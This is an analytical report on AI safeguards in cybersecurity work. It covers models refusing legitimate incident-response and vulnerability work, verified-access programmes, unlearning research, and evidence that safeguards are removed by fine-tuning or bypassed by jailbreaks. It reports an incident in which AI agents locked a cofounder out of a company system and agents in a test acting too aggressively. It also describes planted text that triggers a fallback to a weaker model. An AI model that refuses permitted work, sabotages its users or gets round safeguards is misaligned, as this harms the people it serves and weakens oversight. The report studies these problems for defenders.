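A second case is much less well documented. OpenCode makes a widely used tool for running AI coding agents. Its Console service stores customers' *API keys*, the secret codes that let software use a provider's models and charge the owner's account. Poireault (2026) reported in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* that an intruder got into an old part of the service on 16 October and may have obtained keys for all three companies' models. OpenCode said the breach affected 1.4% of Console users and linked it to a large-scale distillation attack, in which someone collects a model's answers to train another model on them.

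The models helping with the response reportedly began to refuse partway through, and access to Daybreak Blue then helped. Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, gives approved partners models with fewer restrictions. *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (Moon, 2026) described its division into two tiers in August. Poireault's article, published two days after OpenCode confirmed the breach, does not mention refusals. It is unclear which model refused, what it refused or how much time the new access saved, so the case deserves much less weight than Hugging Face's.

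If the account is right, a model that answers the first questions in an incident may refuse later ones, perhaps because the work moves from general questions to the attacker's code. A team that tests a model with a few easy requests would not discover this.

### Cisco Talos's "safety penalty"

In August, Cisco Talos made a general argument from the Hugging Face case, which Antipov attributes to David Bianco. The argument is about a *safety penalty*, the friction when guardrails meant to protect the public get in the way of legitimate security work. When a model refuses, the analyst has to go back to doing the job by hand, which matters most during a live incident. Cisco Talos argues that attackers avoid this penalty because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse, or strip the safety training from one that does.

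Another part of the argument is that defenders now accept more refusals for a smaller advantage. They had good reason to put up with refusals when commercial models were far ahead, but the newest commercial models have tighter guardrails, and open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning.

Some practitioners agree that the guardrails have tightened. SC Media quotes Krell, of the company Suzu Labs, who still uses Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis. Krell therefore goes without the newer models' abilities. But this is one person's experience, from before Anthropic loosened Fable's guardrails.

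The claim about a shrinking advantage is only partly right. AISI has estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones and how fast the length of tasks models can complete is growing. Together, these estimates imply that in mid-2026 an open-weight model could handle cyber tasks roughly a third to a half as long as the best closed model could. That difference could matter a great deal for finding an unknown flaw in a large program, though it may not matter for decoding a log.

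Talos's account of the Hugging Face breach is also starker than Hugging Face's own. Talos says Hugging Face's "primary cloud LLM" refused "the forensic request", while Hugging Face described several models refusing a large part of the work. Talos's newsletter places the refusal during the breach, although the dates suggest that most of the analysis happened after the agents had lost access.

Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial reason to make defenders worry about gaps in their protection, although the hosting services that Talos names as examples belong to other companies. Hugging Face also has an interest, since open-weight models are central to its business. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, responded to the incident by calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).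 But Hugging Face also wrote of its own experience, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

A more basic difficulty is that companies rarely publicize an incident because a model read the attack logs without refusing, so refusals will be far more common in the public cases than in typical incidents. Some serious cases are probably missing as well, because a company may keep a breach secret or never notice a gap in its timeline where the model declined to read something. A security team therefore can't use these two cases to estimate how likely it is to meet a refusal. They do establish that refusals have disrupted real investigations, and Hugging Face's case shows what kind of material triggered them.

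Talos advises organisations to start by measuring how often their models refuse. If enough of them did this in every incident, including routine ones, and recorded how long each refusal delayed the work, the size of the safety penalty could be estimated from data instead of anecdotes.

### Keeping another model ready

Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident begins. noze recommends naming the model in the response plan and having the team test it in advance. Hugging Face could improvise because it works with open-weight models every day. Talos points out that most organisations can't improvise, and proposes four arrangements that would give them *operational sovereignty*, its term for the final say over what their own AI may do.

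| Arrangement | Main benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Run a model on private hardware or a private cloud | No outside company can refuse a request | High initial cost, months of waiting for chips, and a need for specialist staff |
| Run a chosen model on a hosting company's machines | The host looks after the hardware | Dedicated machines are scarce, and shared ones may bring back filters and data-sharing worries |
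| Use a commercial model and send refused requests to another model | The best commercial models remain available for daily work | The two models may interpret a request differently, and a local fallback means running two systems |
| Share a model across an industry | Members split the cost and set the rules | Members must agree on those rules, and may all need the model at once during a widespread attack |

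Talos wants the organisation that uses the model to control the safeguards, so that a provider's change of policy can't stop an investigation. It does not propose removing them all.

Sending only refused requests to a second, local model looks like the cheapest option for a team that already pays for a commercial one. Talos imagines a *gateway*, a program between the analysts and the models that detects refusals and forwards the refused requests to the local model. The team would lose the privacy that Hugging Face gained, because the commercial provider would still receive every request. A team with live credentials in its logs would need to send those logs straight to the local model.

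The gateway also has to recognise refusals, which is difficult, as the phrase search's errors in the student competition showed. If it doesn't check which model replied, it will count an answer from the older model that stands in for Fable as a success. It will also miss answers that are fluent but wrong.

Talos suggests a smaller model as the fallback, but Hugging Face used one that reportedly matched leading commercial models of the time, and a much smaller one might not have been able to decode the agents' hidden data. A team could test a fallback model by giving it the log of an old incident, including the scrambled data, and checking whether it finds every credential that the original investigators found.

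## Can checking who the user is replace blanket refusal?

Verified access can let defenders do much of the work that guardrails block, but only if they qualify, apply in time and, usually, accept monitoring. In OpenAI's test of advanced cybersecurity requests, the model reserved for vetted organisations completed 95%, while the public model completed 1.5%. Approved users still meet some refusals, and the OpenAI tier that is easier to join doesn't loosen restrictions on the company's newest models. In December 2026, Anthropic also introduced a block that applies even to vetted users.

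Checking who users are has an advantage over a blanket rule because the developer does it before the request arrives. A passport or business registration is harder to fake than a claim of permission typed into a prompt, and it identifies a person or business the developer can ban.

### From chosen partners to open applications

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, organisations it had selected to use the model for securing software. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It made Fable available to the public with the strongest safeguards it had ever applied, and gave a small number of Glasswing partners access to Mythos, which had fewer safeguards.

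Anthropic wrote that legitimate penetration testing and exploit development differ from harmful uses only in context, meaning who is doing the work and who authorised it. It therefore planned to block both kinds of work on Fable until it had better ways to limit them to "known good actors". It also tried to stop Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models could not find. It reasoned that if other models could find a flaw anyway, it was better to let Fable find and fix it.

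Anthropic ran a separate scheme for its Opus and Sonnet models, the Cyber Verification Program, with a single level of access. According to BreachLock, a security company that joined, Anthropic reviewed each organisation's explanation of its work case by case and loosened the restrictions for that work on that organisation's account. In October, Anthropic divided the programme into three tiers and added Mythos to all of them, according to its help page, *Cyber Verification Program*. Independent researchers on a paid plan can now apply for a kind of model that Anthropic had limited to hand-picked organisations six months earlier.

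OpenAI promised a similar scheme in December 2025, when it was still deciding which capabilities to offer widely and which to restrict by tier. Its older help page, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, lists three levels: GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, the same model with more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and a specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised offensive testing. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (10 August 2026) introduced the present tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for offensive testing, along with a new specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

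Z.ai, which is known for open weights and made the GLM-5.2 model that Hugging Face used, also limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August. GLM-5.3 had outscored Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities.

### Applying for access

| Tier | Who can apply | What applicants must show | Work it is meant to unlock |
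|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Individuals: identity, a paid plan and a physical security key. Organisations: who they are and what defensive work they do | Incident response, malware analysis, vulnerability triage, patch validation |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Stronger verification and access controls | Penetration testing, exploit development, use of specialised cyber models |
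| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID, business details for an organisation, a description of the work | Incident response, malware analysis, vulnerability validation |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Evidence of professional testing work, background checks, tighter account security | Penetration testing, exploit development |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems, and work that the tier below can't cover | Testing of power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |

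Individuals applying for Daybreak Blue spend most of their effort securing their account. OpenAI requires them to register two secure sign-in methods, including at least one hardware key. Password sign-in and ordinary email recovery then stop working, so someone who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently. The applicant then verifies their identity, and OpenAI may still reject the application. After approval, the user or an administrator must switch Daybreak on before anything changes.

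Anthropic asks individuals for a passport or similar document, and sometimes a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and confirms that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. A stolen key would be especially valuable if it gave access to a less restricted model, and the OpenCode breach showed how an intruder might obtain such a key.

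A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for a publicly catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report, work statement or client reference. These requirements make impersonation harder, but they exclude a capable tester who has just started a one-person business.

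Some work stays off limits at every tier. Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference, as well as any request with a stated malicious purpose. In an email published by Fintable (2026), Anthropic's safeguards team said that ransomware development remains blocked whatever the customer's status. OpenAI allows Daybreak users to test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

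By default, approval also covers only the customer's own security work. A firm that wants to use Claude on a client's systems needs separate approval for each service, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept products that let the client prompt the model. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a separate partner programme for bringing Daybreak models into security products and managed services. A small company that hires a contractor to protect it therefore depends on the contractor being approved.

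### How much approval changes

At the August launch, OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as chaining exploits, bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

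Daybreak Blue made almost no difference here because it removed only the screening around the model, and the refusals GPT-5.6 Sol had learned in training remained. OpenAI had to train a different model to reduce those. The test covers work that Blue was never meant to unlock, so it doesn't show how much Blue helps with malware analysis or incident response, and OpenAI gives no comparable figure for those. The test also measures only whether the model responded to a request, not whether the resulting exploit worked.

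Approving users does not necessarily end refusals. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model for vetted users, completed 57.3% of these requests, and OpenAI acknowledges that security researchers complained of persistent refusals.

Fewer refusals did not always mean better results. The specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter reports. GPT-5.6 Sol also did better on one exploit-writing test when both models had the standard 300 turns. An approved team may therefore want access to both models.

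Since August, Blue has fallen behind OpenAI's releases. It reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards unless the user has Red. Individuals can't apply for Red, although OpenAI has made some exceptions. An independent researcher who wants fewer refusals must usually choose an older or less capable model. OpenAI says it is working to reduce refusals on Astra for Blue users. Anthropic's lowest tier, by contrast, includes Mythos 5.2.

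### The weaker model behind Fable

Defenders without approval still have the fallback from Fable to Claude Opus 4.8. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus was far better than an outright refusal. It also reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback.

That figure is weak evidence about defenders because it covers all users, most of whom presumably never ask about security. It also counts fallbacks triggered by biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model. If only one session in fifty involved security work, every one of those sessions could have triggered a fallback and the 95% figure could still be correct.

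Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, gives a more useful comparison. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its public safeguards on, and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% with the looser safeguards for trusted users. Both use the same underlying model, so the safeguards probably account for most of the gap of about five points. The benchmark isn't limited to security, which suggests that the safeguards also hinder some ordinary technical work.

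Anthropic says it gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because of the model's greater cyber ability, while it worked on making the classifiers more robust and reducing false positives. Falling back to Opus reduces the effect of that margin, but it doesn't give defenders the greater ability they chose Fable for. Opus also has cyber safeguards, so it may refuse too.

### Why confirming a flaw can take an exploit

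OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to examine V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model found a flaw that made V8's compiler skip a safety check, which might let a malicious program read or overwrite other objects' memory. V8 keeps that memory in a sandbox, and escaping it would generally take a second flaw, which the model also found. By combining the two, OpenAI's researchers could establish how far an attacker would get. They reported the findings to Google, which fixed the first flaw.

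A flaw that an outsider can reach may still be harmless because another protection blocks the attack. OpenAI writes that vulnerability researchers have to reproduce the unexpected behaviour and determine whether anyone can exploit it in practice. A model that describes a possible flaw but refuses to help test it leaves the maintainer with one more unconfirmed report.

Ordinary engineers need similar help. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a senior product engineer describes wanting to know whether attackers could adapt a published exploit to attack the engineer's own services. Claude refused and pointed to an older model, which also resisted. In Anthropic's current tiers, checking whether a known flaw is real falls under Defense Access, while developing exploits requires Red Team Access. With a flaw like the one in V8, checking whether it is real turns into developing an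 exploit partway through.

There is less evidence of what vetted outsiders have achieved than of what the developers found themselves. OpenAI also reports using GPT-5.6-Cyber to find three critical vulnerabilities in a popular database, at least five in a mobile operating system, and, in an operating-system kernel, more than 400 that could give an intruder higher privileges. When it announced these, it was still working with partners and open-source developers to disclose and fix them. In a testimonial OpenAI chose for its launch announcement, outside user Jared Atkinson, of the security company SpecterOps, said the model had needed less than a day for tasks that earlier models had failed to finish in weeks of on-and-off attempts.

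The available totals for Glasswing are second-hand. Winsome Marketing, citing The Hacker News, reports more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, of which 1,094 had confirmed ratings. BreachLock puts the total at more than 23,000 issues, presumably including less serious ones. Most of the 10,000 may lack confirmed ratings because of a backlog in checking rather than a high rate of false alarms. Neither total measures how many flaws were fixed, which determines whether users became safer.

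### Waiting, passports and stored data

The engineer was doing a much simpler job than exploit testing when the safeguards stopped the work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had found an easily fixed security problem in the engineer's own product. Anthropic lists fixing simple vulnerabilities as benign, so the block looks like a mistake. The engineer could apply for verification, but objected because it meant waiting several business days, handing over an identity document and giving up any exemption from data storage, with no guarantee of approval.

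Approval can take anywhere from a few hours to more than two weeks. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* set a target of seven business days, and the current version sets a target of two days for Defense Access. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked one morning and Anthropic approved within three hours. Red Team Access has a two-week target, which Anthropic says it is missing because of high demand. Specialized Access has no target, because Anthropic reviews each organisation in depth with the US government.

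Even a two-day wait for access is long during an intrusion. Hugging Face probably completed its whole analysis in about three days. Applying in advance is safer, because a team that applies only after its first refusal could lose most of that time. However, OpenCode's responders reportedly gained access to Daybreak Blue during their incident.

The identity checks affect some work that Anthropic considers harmless. It had listed malware reverse engineering as a benign use that Fable's classifiers were not meant to block. By October, it was warning that the classifiers might interrupt malware analysis on its public models and telling affected professionals to apply for verification. Some defenders must therefore show a passport to get reliable help with this work.

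Data storage is a harder conflict. Anthropic requires it so that it can monitor approved users for misuse, which makes sense when those users have the least restricted models. But a responder's stored data could include an attacker's logs, customer records and working credentials. In April, Anthropic's application form, *Cyber Use Case*, declared organisations with zero data retention ineligible. Customers who hold a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can now use the programme internally without storage, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud systems they control. The engineer's complaint therefore still applies to many customers, but not all. OpenAI approves Daybreak and zero data retention separately, so a customer approved for Daybreak doesn't automatically get zero data retention.

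Approved users can also get inconsistent answers. Anthropic warns them that they may still have permitted work refused or blocked while it refines its safeguards, and its email to Fintable offers a form for disputing these decisions. OpenAI explains that a request may look high-risk or be too ambiguous to complete safely, and asks customers to send support the details of any clearly defensive request that its systems block. These reports may help the companies correct their classifiers, but they are less useful to somebody who needs an answer within the hour.

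OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. The company has also withdrawn access from some individual Blue users because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but didn't promise to restore their access.

### Excluding defenders by nationality

A developer can correctly verify who someone is and still exclude them. Anthropic considers the legal environment an applicant works in, including whether someone could force the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region.

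The US government went much further in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government issued an export-control order requiring the company to bar foreign nationals from both models, wherever they were. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

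The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and found that many could identify the same flaws and that all of them, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It concluded that the method had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if its tests are right, the order took two strong models away from defenders without denying attackers much.

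Dozens of security leaders warned that the order could weaken US defences, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, told Axios that it set "a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". That prediction became weaker when the controls were lifted, and Anthropic has since opened Mythos to many more users. But the company now holds identity documents for some of them, which could make it easier to apply a future nationality rule to foreign defenders alone.

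### An encryption block with no exemption

On 8 December 2026, Anthropic banned customers from using Claude to develop new or improved ways of breaking widely used encryption. The ban also covers new techniques for solving the mathematical problems that keep this encryption secure. *Anthropic's new Claude safeguards explained* (Okeke, 2026) reports that the safeguards apply to every customer using Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, including members of the Cyber Verification Program.

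The ban came days after Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to break encryption* (Constantin, 2026) reports that those findings prompted a warning from the US National Security Agency on 2 December, which urged a fast move to newer encryption. Both companies said they would stop their models from helping to build attacks on encryption.

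Customers can still add encryption to their software, look for bugs in encryption code and replace outdated settings. Anthropic expects the safeguards to affect fewer than six in 100,000 Opus sessions, but again, the effect is concentrated among certain users. Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards may block people who design new encryption or work in related mathematics such as number theory, and the blocked work could be most of what some of them use Claude for. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company was working to reduce these mistaken blocks.

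Mythos Preview helped find an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, as Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July. The attack significantly weakened HAWK but affected no system in use, so defenders learned of the weakness before anyone's security depended on the scheme. The new safeguards also cover attacks on the encryption meant to replace today's standards, so they might now block a verified outside researcher who tried similar work with Claude.

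Vetting is less useful here because the main danger may come from the result, not the person requesting it. When a researcher finds a flaw in Chrome, Google can fix it and release an update. A new attack on a standard encryption method could threaten every system that uses it, and even honest researchers can publish too early or have their files stolen. Replacing the method also takes much longer than patching a browser. Okeke notes that US plans allow federal systems to keep using algorithms vulnerable to quantum computers until 2035.

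The ban may not last long enough to cover that change. Eylam Milner, of the security company Echo, told Okeke that such safeguards "buy time, not safety", because open models usually catch up with leading developers in five or six months. Catching up could take longer in this case, since Anthropic and OpenAI had not released the models that found the weaknesses.

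## Why may hardening a finished model fail?

Developers can harden a finished model by training it to refuse harmful requests or by trying to erase its dangerous knowledge. Either way, most of that knowledge usually stays in the model. Anyone who has the weights can recover it with a little more training, and users of a hosted model can sometimes get past its refusals. Hardening also tends to damage related skills that defenders use. Hardening works best in a hosted service, where the developer can watch for misuse, repair a failed safeguard and close an abuser's account.

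### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

Hardening a finished model may fail because the model can retain what it learned in pretraining. A model trained to decline questions about how malware survives a restart is as useless to someone who asks once as a model that never learned the subject. But further training only has to undo the first model's refusal, whereas it has to teach the second model the subject from the beginning.

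O'Brien and colleagues quote the "wrapper" account of later training from Jain and colleagues, who found that further training on a relevant task revives a hidden capability with very little data. Retraining can therefore test whether a skill is missing or only hidden. A skill that comes back almost at once was there all along, but if the model needs as much material as one that never had the skill, the skill was probably missing. Several researchers have argued that a model that resists many kinds of tampering probably lacks the ability.

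Refusal training can fail in three ways: people who download a model can remove its refusals, people who use a hosted model can get around them with deceptive prompts, and the model can refuse to help with legitimate work.

Removing protections from a finished model takes little computation. O'Brien and colleagues report that others can consistently undo existing protections, even those designed to resist tampering, "within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer". A step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of text. At the speed of the researchers' own tests on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, 500 steps would take about 50 minutes on two high-end chips. A leading open-weight model is far larger and would need more hardware, but removing its protections would still take a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it.

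Users can also remove safeguards by accident. Training on harmless text has undone some safeguards, and companies routinely train open-weight models on their own documents. A hospital that trains a model on its records might weaken the model's refusals.

Deception works differently because the user of a hosted model can change only what the model reads. A false story about who is asking or why works only because the model still contains the answer. This is the main appeal of erasing knowledge instead of training the model to refuse.

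The third failure affects users who have not tried to defeat the safeguard. When a developer trains a model to refuse more firmly so that it is harder to deceive, the model may also refuse more requests from honest users.

### Erasing security knowledge after training

*Machine unlearning* is an attempt to delete chosen knowledge from a trained model. The best-known early attempt to do this with security knowledge is in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge that is close to dangerous information but not dangerous enough to keep secret.

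The cybersecurity part, WMDP-Cyber, has 2,225 questions. About two-thirds concern finding flaws and preparing attacks, for example by reading code or analyzing network traffic. Li and colleagues focused on this stage because it is often the hardest part of an attack, and because less skilled people can reuse an exploit once someone has packaged it.

They also developed an unlearning method called CUT. It works on *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The researchers gave the original model two short prompts, one describing it as a novice at a subject such as penetration testing and the other as an expert. They subtracted the expert activations from the novice ones. The difference, *h*, is a direction meant to represent not knowing the subject. CUT then adjusts the model to make this quantity small, averaged over many passages:

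*L* = ‖*M*′(*x*) − (*M*(*x*) + *c·h*)‖² + *α*‖*M*′(*y*) − *M*(*y*)‖²

Here *M* gives the original model's activations and *M*′ the adjusted model's, *x* is a passage about hacking, and *y* is ordinary text. The left-hand term pushes the adjusted model's activations on hacking text towards the novice direction, and *c* sets how far. The right-hand term keeps its activations on ordinary text close to the original model's, and *α* sets that term's weight.

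Li and colleagues applied CUT to two open-weight models, removing biology and cybersecurity knowledge together. They measured the side effects with MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. Scores are percentages, and guessing gives 25% on WMDP-Cyber.

| Test | Zephyr-7B: before | Zephyr-7B: after | Yi-34B: before | Yi-34B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| MMLU: computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |
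| MMLU: college computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
| MMLU: all subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |

CUT lowered Zephyr's score on the intended measure to the level of guessing, and Yi's close to it. Three other methods tested on Zephyr removed less cybersecurity knowledge and lowered its overall MMLU score more than CUT did.

The side effect on ordinary security knowledge was severe, especially for the larger model, Yi. Its score on MMLU's computer security questions fell 38 points, more than twice its fall on WMDP-Cyber. Computer security is one of MMLU's 57 subjects, so this lowers an equally weighted average by only about 0.7 points. A developer who checked only the average could report a modest drop and release a model that had lost much of its introductory security knowledge.

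The choice of training text helps to explain the damage. The researchers used Wikipedia articles as the text that CUT should leave alone, because the method worked better when that text was very different from the hacking material. The procedure therefore did not specify which security knowledge the model should keep. The list of subjects to unlearn also included malware analysis and vulnerability research, which defenders do as well as attackers.

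Li and colleagues acknowledged that CUT removed too much, and warned that erasing dual-use security knowledge "may harm defenders as much as attackers". They considered WMDP's cybersecurity questions useful for measuring what a model knows, but less suitable than its biology questions for deciding what to erase, because some biological knowledge is mainly offensive.

The questions are a limited measure of what a model can do. A model can know facts about attacks without being able to carry one out, and a multiple-choice test can't show whether it could complete a long task on a cyber range. Test-taking tricks can also raise a score. O'Brien and colleagues found that choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the biology questions.

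### The knowledge came back

A model that scores no better than guessing may have lost the knowledge, or may still have it but not use it. Li and colleagues ran several tests to tell which. They trained simple probes to read the right answers from the model's activations, and the probes did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated jailbreak on one cybersecurity question. It quickly got an answer from the original Yi model but only gibberish from the unlearned one, even after more than seven hours. One question is a very small sample, and developers would not want a product that outputs gibberish, but both results suggested that CUT had done more than teach the model to refuse.

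By contrast, retraining restored a model's WMDP-Cyber score. The researchers applied CUT to Mistral-7B, the model on which Zephyr is based, and then trained it further on computing text. They concluded that CUT does not protect a model whose weights are public.

The paper leaves unclear how much of that recovery was relearning, because it describes the text inconsistently. In one place it calls the text the general computing collection, which covers subjects such as databases and web development, and in another the collection about hacking. If general computing text restored the score, the hacking knowledge must have stayed in the model. If the researchers used hacking text, the model may have learned some of the material afresh. Comparing the model with one that never saw the hacking material would help distinguish these cases. O'Brien and colleagues made that comparison for biology, and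 their filtered models resisted relearning more than ten times as long as models with protections added after training.

Unlearning also did poorly in later tests. O'Brien and colleagues cite work by Łucki and colleagues, Che and colleagues, and Deeb and Roger among the evidence that further training quickly undoes these protections. They also say that existing unlearning methods are prone to major side effects and hard to evaluate. Their explanation is that it is hard for training to change a finished model's internal knowledge deeply enough to prevent recovery.

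*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) presents a newer method that lowers WMDP-Cyber accuracy further than RMU, the successor to CUT, while keeping MMLU accuracy slightly higher. The researchers tested it on Phi-1.5B and on Zephyr-7B, which the 2024 work also used. Damaging less of the surrounding knowledge would help defenders. But CUT also lowered Zephyr's WMDP-Cyber score to the level of guessing, so a low score is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone unless the score stays low after retraining. Both models are very small by late-2026 standards, and neither could do anything like the cyber work that now worries developers.

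### When a refusal turns against the user

A false refusal normally wastes the user's time, but an incident at a small company in November 2026 raised the possibility of greater harm. A group of AI agents locked one of the cofounders out of the company's AI system. The lockout lasted more than 24 hours, according to *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026).

The other cofounder blamed the model's safeguards. In *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, simeon_c (2026) described a trade-off between preventing misuse and preventing *misalignment*, which here means a model acting against the people it is supposed to serve. The piece appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post.

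Developers train models to withstand persistent and skilled attempts to get help with an attack. simeon_c believes that resistance this strong inevitably turns from a narrow rule about certain answers into something like a value, which the model applies to anything that resembles the forbidden subject. When a user's work comes close to that subject, the model may then treat the user as an opponent and take drastic steps to stop the work. simeon_c compares the effect to trauma and paranoia in people.

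Parts of this argument are plausible. Refusals do spread to innocent requests, and a model that has learned to resist every justification will also resist a true one. But the evidence for the further step, from declining to help to acting against the user, is one incident. The agents might have misunderstood a request or followed a badly written instruction, and whatever the cause, somebody had given them enough control over the system to lock a person out. Blaming the safeguards would require running the same task many times with stronger and weaker ones to see whether lockouts became more or less common. simeon_c had also long expected such a trade-off, which makes it easier to read a confusing event as confirmation.

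simeon_c also points out that recent incidents of AI misbehaviour have clustered around cybersecurity and tests of cyber ability. That pattern has a simpler explanation. Testers give models attack tools and tell them to break into things, so a model that goes too far does its damage there. In the case of Hugging Face, OpenAI had switched off its production classifiers for the test, and the agents pursued their task too aggressively instead of refusing it. Too strong a safeguard is an unlikely cause of that.

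The post is more careful about evidence than its language suggests, and it proposes three studies:

- Researchers could give a model a series of tasks, from plainly unrelated to cybersecurity to closely related, and measure how often it acts against the user. simeon_c predicts a steep rise near cybersecurity.
- OpenAI and Anthropic could each count the serious recent attacks that used their models, and double the number to estimate the share that involved closed models. If the share passed half, simeon_c would remove the safeguards trained into the models.
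- Developers could compare versions of a model with different learned safeguards and different outside filters, to find out which of them, if either, causes the behaviour.

The comparison of versions is the most valuable because only it varies the safeguards. A rise in misbehaviour near cybersecurity could have other causes, such as the greater power that security tasks give an agent. Comparing Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, which share a model, would test simeon_c's "weakly held belief" that filters alone might cause misbehaviour, since a filter can end an agent's session. It would not test learned refusals, which would need separately trained versions.

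We would learn less from counting attacks than simeon_c hopes. Doubling one company's number assumes that the two companies have equal shares and that no other closed model matters. More seriously, the count would include only attackers whom the safeguards failed to stop. A high share for closed models could mean that the safeguards are useless, or that closed models are so much better that attackers put up with the safeguards.

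Before any of these results are in, simeon_c's best guess is that developers should remove the vast majority of cybersecurity safeguards, including filters that end a session, and help companies adopt AI for defence. simeon_c accepts that this would give unskilled attackers more help, but expects law-abiding companies to gain more. For biology, the proposal keeps the classifiers and removes only the safeguards trained into the model. One lockout is not enough evidence to justify a change of that size, and simeon_c agrees that it needs experimental evidence.

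Four days later, hadad drew a narrower conclusion from the same incident. hadad argues that safeguards are necessary, but that a model should refuse passively, by stopping and telling the user. The provider, not the agent, should decide whether to ban an account or call the authorities. An agent that sabotages its user has learned that harming people is acceptable when it judges the cause good enough, and it may apply that lesson outside cybersecurity.

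Destructive refusals also create a new weakness. If an agent locks out anyone who looks malicious, an attacker can get an honest person locked out by making them look malicious. hadad sees a similar risk in switching to a weaker model when a conversation turns to cybersecurity. Hostile text planted where an agent will read it could trigger the switch and leave the work to a model that is easier to fool. Anthropic's fallback from Fable to an older model may carry this risk. Competent attackers can also isolate their agents so that a destructive refusal damages nothing they value.

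hadad's proposal deals with the lockout at much lower cost than removing the safeguards. A company can also protect itself by not letting agents change who has access to its systems. Passive refusal would not help if simeon_c is right that the training itself makes models hostile to their users, but there is not yet good evidence that it does.

### What a hosted service can do after a safeguard fails

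The weaknesses of hardening matter less when the developer keeps the weights. Customers can't retrain the model at will, and if a safeguard fails, the developer can see the failure, change the safeguard and remove the user.

Monitoring helps most when refusals are good but imperfect. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra's learned refusals failed to stop about 8.5% of requests. If attempts were independent, someone who made eight would succeed at least once about half the time (1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.51). Real attempts are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but a single refusal rate is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. A hosted service can notice the first seven attempts and put stricter limits on the account before the eighth, whereas nobody sees the attempts made on a downloaded model.

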